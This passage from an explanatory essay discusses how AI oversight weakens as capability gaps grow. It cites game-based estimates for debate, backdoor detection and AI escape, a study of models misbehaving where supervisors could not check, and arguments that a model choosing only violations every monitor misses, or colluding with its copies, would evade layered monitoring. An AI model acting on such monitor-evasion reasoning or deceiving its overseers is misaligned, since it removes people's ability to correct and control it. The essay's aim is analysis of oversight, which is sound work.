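A capable process may also produce work that its monitor cannot judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight worsens as the capability gap between the two grows. The researchers had language models play games in which one side tried to defeat the other's oversight, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11.

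Each model had one rating for general capability, taken from the public ranking Chatbot Arena, and others for how well it played each side of each game. From the relationship between these ratings, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general capability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
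| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is hardly better than guessing, which would give 50%. At larger gaps, the estimates were generally lower still.

These figures already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Smaller capability gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is about 66%. A single step works best when the game strongly favors the stronger side.

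The kind of task matters as well as the size of the gap. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the attackers more, because stronger attackers were more likely to write code that worked, though they did not hide their backdoors any better.

The percentages are rough, because they come from lines fitted to games between models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told the attackers to be deceptive. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and in Wargames another language model decided what happened. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes research in which strong models trained with the judgments of weaker ones met their supervisors' expectations but misbehaved in areas the supervisors could not evaluate. This became more common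 as the capability gap grew.

Access to a stronger model's written reasoning can make up for some of the gap, but it helps less if the model writes down less, as GPT-6 Astra does.

### Layered monitors or known aims

One response to these limits is to use several imperfect monitors that fail for different reasons. Moser and colleagues recommend combining time limits, restrictions on what an agent may change, isolated test environments, gradual release and cautious checks. Schneider's result supports part of this approach, since monitors that watch a process and halt it can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. The random programs also support it, since most violations by a process that is not trying to evade its monitors will be fairly easy to catch, and another monitor with different weaknesses will catch many of the rest.

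The opposing view is that monitoring cannot replace knowing what the process is trying to do. Layers of monitors with unrelated misses let little through only if the process does not choose violations that every layer will miss. If a process could predict which violations would get through, and committed only those, the monitors would never catch it, even if nobody had tampered with them and every test result was accurate. Copies of the same model might also collude, so a developer should not count them as separate layers.

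This is a strong objection, but it does not offer a substitute for monitoring. Nobody can yet read a model's aims directly, so developers have to infer them from its behavior, its activations and its own reports, the same evidence that monitors use. Rice's theorem also applies to aims if a developer defines them by what the process would do in every situation. Even auditors given written explanations of a model's activations usually failed to find its hidden motivation.

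Layered monitoring seems reasonable when the monitors are about as capable as the process, its errors are not attempts to evade them, and people can reverse the damage from any errors they miss. A developer can measure the capability gap and limit the damage in advance. It is much harder to establish whether the process is trying to evade its monitors. A record of past catches cannot settle this, because a process that evaded them only when it would succeed would leave the same record as one that never tried.
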